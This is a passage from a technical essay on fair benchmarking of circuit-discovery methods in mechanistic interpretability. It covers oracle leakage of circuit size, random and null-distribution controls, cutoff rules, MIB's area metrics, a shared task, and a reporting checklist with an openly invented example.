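| 4 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.40 / 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.50 |
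| Mean | 0.76 / 0.65 | 0.76 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

A scores 0.11 higher than B when both methods get the true size, but 0.15 lower when neither does. Knowing the size raises A's score by 0.29 on average and B's by 0.03. Withholding it therefore lowers A's score by 0.26 more than B's, which reverses the ranking because A led by only 0.11.

The third column helps to explain why A loses. With a size taken from other tasks, A does better than with its own rule and beats B under the same condition, so the problem is A's stopping rule and not its ranking. A user could cut A's ranking at the sizes that B chooses. That gives F1 scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.57, 0.80 and 0.60, for an average of 0.71, which beats both methods without using any oracle information. A benchmark that only reported results at the true size would not show that B's stopping rule was worth using with A's ranking.

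### Uncertainty over tasks

Five tasks are a small sample, and a bootstrap gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on which tasks were included. Each repetition draws five tasks at random with replacement and recomputes the averages. Every draw of a task includes its results for both methods under all conditions, so the comparison stays paired and differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

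Five tasks give only $5^5 = 3{,}125$ equally likely draws, so we can go through all of them. Over the middle 95% of draws, A's lead at the true size ranges from 0.07 to 0.16. Without a reference, it ranges from −0.30 to 0.00, and B leads in 96% of all draws. The change in A's lead ranges from 0.10 to 0.40.

These intervals are probably too narrow, since the bootstrap only resamples the same five tasks. An exact test that flips the signs of the five differences can't give a two-sided p-value below $2/32 = 0.0625$, even if all five have the same sign. A report on so few tasks should therefore give the difference for every task and not rely on the interval.

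Resampling also has to account for dependence between results. *Explanation Multiplicity* compares pairs of circuits but resamples the settings that produced them, because two pairs that share a setting aren't independent. Related tasks aren't independent either. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained a circuit-finding system on twelve tasks, four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion. For a gap measured on those tasks, resampling should draw whole families rather than individual tasks, but three families are too few for a useful confidence interval.

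### Indirect evidence on the size of the gap

Khadka's experiments show how much a circuit size chosen without a reference can differ from the reference size. Khadka measured faithfulness by $f = 1 - KL/KL_{\text{cut}}$, where $KL_{\text{cut}}$ is the empty circuit's divergence from the model, and compared the smallest circuits that reached $f \geq 0.9$. We can compare their sizes with those of Conmy and colleagues' reference circuits, which have 1,041 edges for IOI and 262 for Greater-Than. The highest F1 in the table is what a circuit of that size would get if it overlapped with the reference as much as possible.

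| Method | IOI edges | Highest possible F1 | Greater-Than edges | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 211 | 0.34 | 84 | 0.49 |
| EAP-IG | 1,000 | 0.98 | 100 | 0.55 |
| Khadka's trained system | 1,123 | 0.96 | 464 | 0.72 |

With this rule, ACDC could not exceed an F1 of about 0.34 on IOI, even if every edge it chose were correct. At the reference size, the limit would be 1. The gap between the two scores could therefore be large, but its size is unknown because nobody has checked how many of the 830 edges ACDC would add to reach the reference size are correct. The two studies also used different prompts and slightly different edge graphs. A user might well prefer ACDC's smaller circuit, which is about as faithful as the other two, so part of any gap measured here would come from the size of the reference rather than a failing of ACDC.

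The rule can also fail. On a task about capital cities, none of the three ACDC thresholds that Khadka tried produced a circuit that reached 0.9, and the best circuit got 0.72. Using several faithfulness scores doesn't reliably prevent picking the wrong circuit either. Geng and colleagues found 1,354 comparisons between discovered circuits on tasks with human references, and 3,019 on InterpBench, in which three different scores were all better for the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

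The third condition could follow the method in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which describes choosing ACDC-style thresholds on a control set of prompts, by circuit size and faithfulness, then applying the same threshold to four other sets. Moving to a neighbouring threshold changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, but changed how well the circuits worked on other prompts by at most 5.5 percentage points. A score against a reference circuit would be much more sensitive to the threshold. If a circuit grows from $K$ to $3K$ edges, the denominator of F1 doubles, so F1 falls unless the number of true edges doubles too.

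*No Fixed Configuration Is Best* (2026) provides a direct measurement from schema matching, the task of pairing up columns from different databases. Its system must also recognise when a column has no match, which requires a threshold. On data from a company's business software, F1 was 51.7 when the system always proposed a match, 81.0 with a threshold chosen on a hospital data set, and 93.4 with the best threshold for the company data itself. Tuning on the test task's own answers therefore added 12.4 points over a threshold that a user could have had. The best thresholds differed, perhaps because 65% of the company's columns had no match, against 42% of the hospital's. In circuit benchmarks, the share of true edges also differs between tasks.

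The work by Choe and colleagues on drawing boxes around objects supports the same conclusion. Together these results make a sizeable gap in circuit discovery plausible, but they give no estimate for any particular method and don't justify the claim that a published ranking of methods would reverse. *IBCircuit* already compares methods at ten sizes, so estimating the gap would only require marking the size each method would choose by itself and the size of the reference.

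### Controls that know only the leaked fact

The oracle gap compares a method's scores with and without the leaked fact. It also helps to measure how well someone could score from the leaked fact alone. When the fact is the circuit's size, $K$ edges, the control is a random circuit of that size, which has an expected F1 of $K/N$ in a model with $N$ edges.

A tuned cutoff needs a different control, namely a random ranking that gets the same tuning. Its expected F1 with $k$ edges is

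$$\frac{2kK}{N(k+K)},$$

which increases with $k$, so tuning tends to favour keeping nearly everything.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) includes a random ranking of this kind. The method retrains a model so that one behaviour depends on fewer edges, and the paper compares the result with circuits found in the original model at similar accuracy. On average, the original model's circuits were 8.1 times as large as the retrained model's when found with EAP-IG, 18.4 times with EAP, and 103 times with a random order put through the same sweep of sizes. The comparison with the random order shows that the EAP-IG and EAP rankings make the circuits much smaller, which the first two figures alone could not show.

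The control should match the circuit size in every comparison, not just on average. *Explanation Multiplicity* turned each circuit into a statement about its size and which layers it was in, then measured how often two statements differed. With all sizes pooled, statements from discovered circuits differed more often than those from random ones (73% against 68%). At equal size, they differed less often (27% against 42%). The order reverses because random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touch every component of GPT-2 small and always give the same statement.

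How the random circuits are drawn also matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, every discovered circuit beat all 100 random sets of the same number of edges. But these sets didn't have to form connected paths, and an edge that lies on no path from input to output can't contribute anything. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) divides a circuit's lead over the random average by the standard deviation of the random scores. If nearly all random circuits score close to zero, that standard deviation is tiny and even a mediocre circuit looks excellent, so papers should report the undivided lead as well.

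Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used a harder control in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They built random circuits by adding whole paths from input to output until the circuit had a given number of edges. They drew 100 circuits of each size and tested whether the published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits built this way. To pass at the usual 5% significance level, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100. They tested six circuits, two from compiled Tracr models and four from trained models.

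The published IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The circuits for documentation strings and for induction (repeating a sequence that occurred earlier in the text) passed against random circuits with 30%. This is good evidence that the references aren't arbitrary, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit with 90% of the edges would still lack around 96 of the 963 in the IOI reference, and losing a few important ones may be enough to ruin its performance.

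Removing the circuit gave a less clear result. It did more damage than removing equally many edges from the rest of the model, but not always more than removing a random circuit drawn from the whole model. With counterfactual replacement values, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing every edge. This did not happen when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead, so the result of a random control also depends on the ablation method.

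Shi and colleagues also found that removing about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, or a fifth of the IOI circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness. They describe the circuit for documentation strings as minimal in their main text but as not minimal in their appendix. So a benchmark that reveals the size of one of these reference circuits partly reveals how many unnecessary edges the analysts left in. A method that stops after finding the necessary edges would lose recall, and using the reference size would help only by making it add edges that hardly matter.

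Discovered circuits don't always beat random ones. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) reports that ACDC's circuits performed about as well as random baselines on IOI and one other task. An ACDC circuit can contain mostly correct edges and still be too small to perform the task, so a benchmark needs a random control for behaviour as well as for overlap with the reference. It should also report the empty circuit's score alongside these controls. Zhang and colleagues include an empty circuit at the start of their curves, and on InterpBench it gets an average SHD of only 3.31.

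For feature attribution, the matching control is an explanation built from the label alone. One could choose a fixed set of pixels or words for each class and show it for every input with that label, regardless of the input's content. No benchmark seems to report exactly this control, although the word-picking test in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* comes close.

A low score for this control doesn't rule out a leak. In the earlier example with two clues, each right 80% of the time, suppose the control shows clue A for class 1 and clue B for class 0. An evaluator trained together with the control would learn this code and reach 100% accuracy. An evaluator that only reads the clue's value would get 80%, the same as for a clue chosen without the label. But with that second evaluator, a method that uses the label and the input together reaches 96%. The control therefore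 detects explanations that transmit the label as a code, but detecting the other kind of leak requires running the method once with the true label and once with the predicted one. The no-access run for language-model agents has a similar role, since it measures what an agent can score from memory and guesswork.

### A lesson from causal discovery

The best example of such a control comes from research on inferring cause and effect from data. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) examined benchmarks that generate a random causal graph, simulate data from it, and test whether a method can recover the graph. Newer methods such as NOTEARS and GOLEM had scored very well on them.

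The simulated data gave the causal order away. If A causes B with strength $w$, and $N_B$ is the random noise in B, then

$$\text{Var}(B) = w^2\,\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(N_B).$$

B varies more than A whenever $w$ is above 1 or below −1. The benchmarks typically drew $w$ with a magnitude between 0.5 and 2, so this condition holds two-thirds of the time, and the noise makes B vary more than A even more often. Reisach and colleagues measured the share of causal paths that run from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. The share averaged more than 0.94 in their simulations, where 0.5 would mean that variance gives no information about the causal order.

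Their control, sortnregress, relies only on this pattern. It sorts the variables by variance, then uses a sparse regression to pick each variable's causes from those before it. On graphs with 10 to 50 variables and 1,000 samples, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM performed far worse, and sortnregress did no better than a random order. In nonlinear simulations, just sorting by variance and drawing every possible edge cut the average error in predicting interventions from 22–63 to 2–25, depending on the type of graph.

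The variances count as oracle information because in practice they depend on the choice of units. Recording a distance in yards instead of metres changes its variance but not the causal relationships. On real protein data, the share was 0.57, and the methods showed no consistent advantage like the one in the simulations. Even after rescaling, Reisach and colleagues could guess the direction of a simulated causal chain better than chance, because correlations between neighbours tend to grow along the chain.

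Yin and colleagues argue that this criticism doesn't apply to CircuitLasso, because the order of the components comes from the transformer's architecture and not from the data. This is right about the direction of the edges, but the method still has to decide which edges exist, and the scale of the activations could reveal that. Compiled Tracr models are the extreme case. Their unused parts output zero, so one could find the circuit's components by listing those whose output ever changes. A benchmark on such models should include this listing as a control, because a discovery method that only matches it provides very little evidence that it can find circuits in other models.

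## Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison gives each method only the information a user would have, and fixes all other choices before anyone sees a score against the reference. The hardest choice is where to cut off a method's ranking. Several rules can set the cutoff without a reference, but all fail in some cases, so a benchmark should test a method's cutoff rule together with its ranking.

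### The steps in order

Designers should first write down the question a user would ask. To answer "Which edges does this model use for IOI?", a method must choose the circuit's size. "Which method finds more true edges with a budget of 1,000?" is also a sensible question, but in that case the user supplies the budget. The question should also specify the type of ablation, since the correct circuit can depend on it.

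The next step is to list every input the method may use and check that a user could supply each one. Developers also pass information to the method when they tune it, so the list should include which settings they tried, how many, and which scores guided them. For a language-model agent, it should also include the cutoff date of the training data.

Organisers then use different models and tasks for development and testing. New prompts alone aren't enough, because a cutoff tuned to the reference circuit will still fit that circuit. Variants of one task belong on the same side of the split. The published IOI and Greater-Than circuits are fine for development but poor for testing, since most people who design these methods know them. For testing, organisers can train new models with InterpBench's procedure and keep the circuits private until the evaluation is over.

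Before the test, the developers freeze the whole procedure that turns a model into a circuit, including the cutoff rule, the treatment of ties, and what to return if the rule finds no acceptable circuit. If a person makes the final choice, that person must not have seen the reference.

The organisers then score each method once on the hidden data, so that developers can't submit many variants and keep the luckiest. It also helps if the organisers run the code themselves, because an uploaded circuit could have come from any procedure.

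The report should give a separate score for each level of information, from the method's own cutoff to the best cutoff in hindsight. The score with the method's own cutoff is the main result.

### Stopping at a faithfulness target

A common rule is to keep the smallest circuit that reaches a chosen level of faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues used 0.85 and Khadka used 0.9. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender in language models, used 0.8 and added edges 10,000 at a time. Anyone using this rule assumes that a circuit below the target lacks something important and that edges added after reaching the target hardly matter.

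Nobody knows the right target in advance, and the circuit's size can depend heavily on it. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained two versions of GPT-2 small on the same text, one in the ordinary way and the other to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs. For each target, the table gives the smallest size, from a fixed list, at which an IOI circuit reached it.

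| Model | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Suppose the ordinary model's true circuit had 1,000 edges. A method could reach an F1 of 1.00 with a target of 85%, but at most 0.40 with 90% and 0.12 with 95%, even if it found every true edge. A researcher who tries several targets and reports the one that best fits the reference is therefore still tuning the cutoff.

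Different methods can also produce circuits of very different sizes for the same target. On IOI, Zhang and colleagues used the 0.85 rule and got an EAP-IG circuit of 6,498 edges and Edge Pruning circuits of 256 to 268 edges. Both methods' circuits met the target but missed most of the model's errors under mean ablation.

A target also does not single out one circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuits strongly non-unique when two of them are faithful within the same tolerance but overlap very little. In *GKnow*, a circuit found for predicting gender from stereotypes was more faithful on a pronoun task than the circuit found for that task.

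### Choosing a point on the frontier

Researchers can plot circuit size against faithfulness for many cutoffs and choose a circuit from the Pareto frontier, instead of fixing a target. This assumes that a good circuit lies on the frontier. The frontier usually contains several circuits, though, so researchers need another criterion to choose one.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies this approach to the circuits with which five Pythia language models copy a token from earlier in a prompt. No reference circuit existed for this task on these models, so the researchers had to choose ACDC's threshold without one. For each model, they ran ACDC with 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001 and measured each circuit on 225 validation prompts. From the frontier, they kept circuits that retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy, had a divergence below 0.5, and fell within an expected range of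 sizes. They then chose one threshold per model by hand, applied it to all five kinds of prompts, and evaluated the resulting circuits on separate test prompts.

The table shows the choices for the copying task and the thresholds for a second task, in which the verb must agree with its subject.

| Model | Edges in the model | Threshold, copying | Share of edges kept | Divergence | Threshold, agreement |
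|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 32.9% | 0.238 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 12.2% | 0.284 | 0.00158 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 4.3% | 0.285 | 0.00158 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9.4% | 0.485 | 0.00158 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2.6% | 0.499 | 0.00063 |

This procedure is a good model for a benchmark in most respects, because the researchers chose the threshold on one set of prompts, froze it and tested it on another. If a reference circuit existed, two steps would need more care, because the expected range of sizes could come from published circuits and the person picking the threshold could remember what the answer should look like. A benchmark could replace that person with a fixed rule, such as taking the smallest circuit that passes the filters.

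But that rule would again be a faithfulness target. The two largest models have divergences just under the limit of 0.5, so this round number may have largely determined the size of their circuits. Another option is to look for the bend in the curve where extra edges stop helping much, but the bend can move when the size axis changes from linear to logarithmic.

### Carrying a threshold over from other models

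A threshold fixed on other models is the easiest rule to freeze, and nobody can tune it on the test reference. But it assumes that scores mean roughly the same thing in every model, and the Pythia thresholds suggest that they often don't. On the copying task, the thresholds for the 410M and 1B models differ by a factor of six, which is two steps on the researchers' list. Moving one step changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, so using the 1B threshold on the 410M model could make the circuit four to nine times too small.

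The chosen threshold can also vary by task. It was the same for both tasks in the two largest models but differed by a factor of six in Pythia-410M. Carrying over a share of edges instead of a threshold works better for some pairs of models. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of edges, and their copying circuits contain 4.3% and 2.6% of them. But the smallest model's copying circuit contains 32.9% of its edges, so a share taken from it would be far too large for the others.

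### Comparing scores with a null distribution

A null distribution is the range of scores a method produces, and how often it produces them, when there is nothing to find. One could run EAP on a copy of the model with random weights, then keep the edges in the real model that score higher than nearly all edges in the copy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for comparisons with randomised networks throughout interpretability research. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to photographs of people, because they hadn't corrected for the number of tests.

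Circuit discovery also requires a very large number of tests. In Conmy and colleagues' version, GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges, and 262 of them belong to the Greater-Than reference circuit. If 1% of the other edges passed by chance, the discovered circuit would contain about 327 false edges, more than the total number of edges in the reference circuit.

Correcting for this takes many random runs. If $R$ random runs give scores $v_1, \dots, v_R$ and the real score is $v$, the usual estimate of the p-value is

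$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : v_r \ge v\}}{R + 1}.$$

With 999 runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the expected share of false discoveries, could then keep either no edges or at least 659 at a limit of 5%. Returning a circuit of 262 edges would need about 2,500 runs.

The rule also assumes that the random network is a sensible comparison. Random weights can change the scale of all the scores, which would make the cutoff too strict or too lenient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists alternatives, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained model, each of which tests something different. An edge can also pass the test without being important, because with enough prompts even a tiny effect becomes distinguishable from chance. The circuit therefore grows with the amount of data.

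To find unnecessary edges, Shi and colleagues add random edges to a circuit and compare the effect of removing an original edge with that of removing an added one. Their null hypothesis is that the original edge matters, which is the reverse of the usual test, so with too little data they keep too many edges rather than too few, as the usual test would.

Testing whole circuits requires fewer corrections, but the result depends on how redundant the model is. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a network that classifies sprays of particles from physics experiments. With only the six attention heads of the proposed circuit, the network's classification AUROC was 0.953. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and 8 of the 200 sets did at least as well as the circuit. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.045. A test that assumed a normal distribution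 would give about 0.25, because the random scores varied widely (standard deviation 0.125). The rank-based p-value is more trustworthy here, but the eight matching sets also show that quite different sets of heads can perform as well as the circuit.

Benchmark organisers can use a stricter null that isn't available to users. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compares a method's output with a known network of genes, then with 999 rewired versions in which every gene keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections. A method that merely favours well-connected genes should score about as well against the rewired networks. The same control would work for reference circuits with a few highly connected components.

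### How often faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Both the faithfulness target and the frontier rely on faithfulness to recognise a good circuit. Geng and colleagues tested this on four language-model tasks with human references and ten InterpBench models. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge-level version of SP 30 times per task, with 100 discovery prompts each time, for 1,680 runs in total. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, and how often it gave the model's answer on 100 test prompts. (For Greater-Than, they measured how often the circuit's answer was a valid year.)

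They then compared pairs of different circuits that the same method had found for the same task. Faithfulness misranks a pair if the circuit it ranks higher does worse on the test prompts. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks. The average loss in test performance, in percentage points, is in parentheses. The columns show which replacement values they used to measure faithfulness.

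| Method | Values from another prompt | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| SP (edges) | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

Geng and colleagues matched every circuit in a task to the size of the reference circuit. This was a legitimate control because the experiment tested a score, not the discovery methods. Comparing two discovered circuits would have required only that they share a size, but Geng and colleagues also compared each one with the reference, so all the circuits had to be the reference's size.

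The first column is the most relevant, because the test prompts also used values from other prompts. The other columns partly measure disagreement between two kinds of ablation. Random guessing would misrank half of the untied pairs, so faithfulness is clearly informative in the first column. The losses there are also small. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, so some of the reversals are probably due to chance.

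Chance is unlikely to explain all the cases where faithfulness misranks two circuits. Geng and colleagues also made circuits without a discovery method, by swapping parts of a reference circuit for parts outside it. On the language-model tasks, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of these circuits, and 333 of the 2,879 reversals involved a loss of at least five points.

The researchers suspected that ablation disturbs the components inside a circuit by giving them unfamiliar inputs. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs that were also reversed on the test prompts, and restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. This shows that such a set usually exists, but because they tried up to 50 sets per pair, it doesn't show that restoring signals at random would help.

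These rates show that a small difference in faithfulness is a poor reason to prefer one circuit over another. They don't directly give the error of a cutoff rule, which compares circuits of different sizes from one ranking. A developer who uses a faithfulness target should also report how often the chosen circuit gives the same answers as the model on new prompts.

### Averaging over circuit sizes

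*MIB* avoids choosing a cutoff by scoring circuits of many sizes. It starts from normalised faithfulness, $f$, which is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model. The task score behind it is the gap in logits between the correct answer and the answer to the counterfactual prompt. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, then

$$CPR = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad CMD = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

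When every circuit has $f \le 1$, CMD equals $1 - CPR$ and the two measures carry the same information. They differ when circuits outdo the model. For a single series of circuits,

$$CMD = 1 - CPR + 2\int_0^1 \max(f(C_k) - 1,\, 0)\,dk.$$

A circuit that outdoes the model therefore raises CPR but also makes CMD worse.

Nobody can test every size, so the benchmark uses ten and joins the results with straight lines:

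$$CPR \approx \sum_{i=1}^{9} (k_{i+1} - k_i)\,\frac{f(C_{k_i}) + f(C_{k_{i+1}})}{2}.$$

CMD uses the same formula with $|1-f|$ in place of $f$. The sizes are unevenly spaced, so their weights in the sum differ greatly.

| Share of edges kept | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.0075 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

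Averaging scores across circuit sizes removes two leaks, because a method no longer needs to be given the true size and its developers can't report only the cutoff that worked best. It also prevents a method from scoring higher merely because its default circuit is larger.

However, the weights heavily favour circuits that are too large to explain much. The three largest sizes make up 85% of the total weight, and the six smallest 7.4%. Conmy and colleagues' IOI reference contains 3.2% of the edges in GPT-2 small, so the sizes closest to it hardly affect the score. Suppose a method's circuits were useless up to 2% of the edges and perfect from 5% upwards. Its CMD would be 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's on IOI in GPT-2 small, even though it couldn't find a working circuit with fewer than about 650 edges.

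The weights also help interpret poor results. A method whose circuits all fail until they include the whole model gets a CMD of 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25. Random scores get a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75 in the benchmark, so the practical range is much narrower than 0 to 1.

Elimadi's two models show how much the weighting can matter. The area under the faithfulness curve was 0.87 for the ordinary model and 0.60 for the robust one, although the robust model needed far fewer edges to reach 90% or 95% faithfulness. It reached 95% with 2,000 of its 32,491 edges, so its average on a linear scale should be close to 1. The 0.60 presumably comes from a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits much more weight. With the weights in the table, the robust model would probably score higher than the ordinary one.

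An average also doesn't show which circuit to study. To explain a model, a user has to choose one of the ten circuits or a size in between, and a method with an excellent average may have no good rule for choosing.

### Public and private test sets

*MIB* divides the prompts for each task into four parts. Researchers find circuits on the training prompts, tune their methods on the validation prompts and check them on a public test set. For the final score, they upload circuits to a leaderboard, which evaluates them on a private test set. IOI has 10,000 training prompts, 10,000 validation prompts and 1,000 prompts in each test set. Its private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test prompts. The multiple-choice task about colours has only 110 training prompts and 50 in each of the other sets.

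The private prompts protect against overfitting to particular sentences. The models and tasks are public, so developers can still tune a method to IOI in GPT-2 small. This tuning doesn't leak the true circuit, because CPR and CMD don't use one, and users could tune for these metrics in the same way on their own models. However, good scores show that a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, not that the method recovered a known mechanism. The exception is the small IOI model, which was trained to contain a known circuit.

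*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used this set-up, held by the BlackboxNLP workshop on analysing language-processing networks. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team combined the scores of several existing methods. Another dropped edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the training data, reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive effects, and chose the circuit by integer optimisation. The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. The table compares one method from each team with a baseline on IOI.

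| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (baseline) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Combined scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

The combined scores did best on CPR and edge selection did best on CMD, so Arad and colleagues name no clear winner. The improvements in CMD are too small to mean much on their own, since a change of 0.025 in faithfulness at the 50% size moves CMD by 0.01. Methods that did well on one model also didn't always do well on others. Path scoring was close to random on Qwen-2.5, and edge selection had a CMD of 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

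The team with the combined scores reported results for 3 of the 11 combinations of model and task, and the edge-selection team reported results for 9. No entry has a result on the model with a known circuit, so the competition provides no evidence about whether the submitted methods recover true edges.

The teams knew the models, the tasks, the type of ablation and both measures. Only the private prompts were hidden from them. They also didn't have to choose a circuit size, because each team uploaded either nine circuits of prescribed sizes or a list of scores, which the organisers cut at the same nine sizes. The tenth size is the full model. The competition was therefore a fair test of rankings and of ways to fill a circuit of a given size, but it didn't test any cutoff rule.

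A fourth team entered two methods for locating causal variables, both adding nonlinear steps to DAS. On questions about a city's country in Llama-3.1, the methods raised the average accuracy over layers from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues caution that such flexible methods may find variables the model doesn't use, as Sutter and colleagues had shown. Private prompts do little to prevent this, because a flexible map can also produce the expected outputs on new prompts.

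### A reporting checklist

Several groups have proposed reporting standards that suit a fair comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state the task, report uncertainty and test against a null. Sheng and Fu ask them to specify which circuit they report, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit by Seth and colleagues, reports preserved behaviour and overlap between components separately because the two can disagree.

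The left column of the table is a checklist based on these proposals and the steps above. The right column fills it in for an imagined method that finds circuits in 20 newly trained models. Each model has 400 edges, 20 of which belong to the true circuit. All the results are invented.

| What to report | Imagined submission |
|---|---|
| Question | Which edges does the model use for its task, when values from another prompt replace the rest? |
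| Inputs | Weights, 200 prompts and the model's outputs; no task answers and no circuit size |
| Development | 12 settings, compared by F1 on the public InterpBench models |
| Test | 20 models with unpublished programs; organisers ran the frozen code once |
| Cutoff rule | Smallest circuit with a faithfulness of 0.90 on validation prompts; random order for ties; an empty circuit if none qualifies (2 models) |
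| Score without a reference | F1 of 0.60 (95% interval over models: 0.53 to 0.67) |
| Errors | 90 false edges and 190 missed edges over all models |
| Score with a cutoff from the development models | F1 of 0.61, keeping 6% of edges |
| Score with the true size | F1 of 0.64, an oracle gap of 0.04 |
| Score with the best cutoff for each model | F1 of 0.69, an oracle gap of 0.09 |
| Baselines | F1 of 0.05 for random circuits of the true size; mean SHD of 14, against 20 for empty circuits |
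| Behaviour on new prompts | Same answer as the model on 93% of prompts, and on 61% of those the model gets wrong |
| Claim | On small models with one task each, the method finds about half of the true edges unaided, and 70% of the edges it selects are correct |
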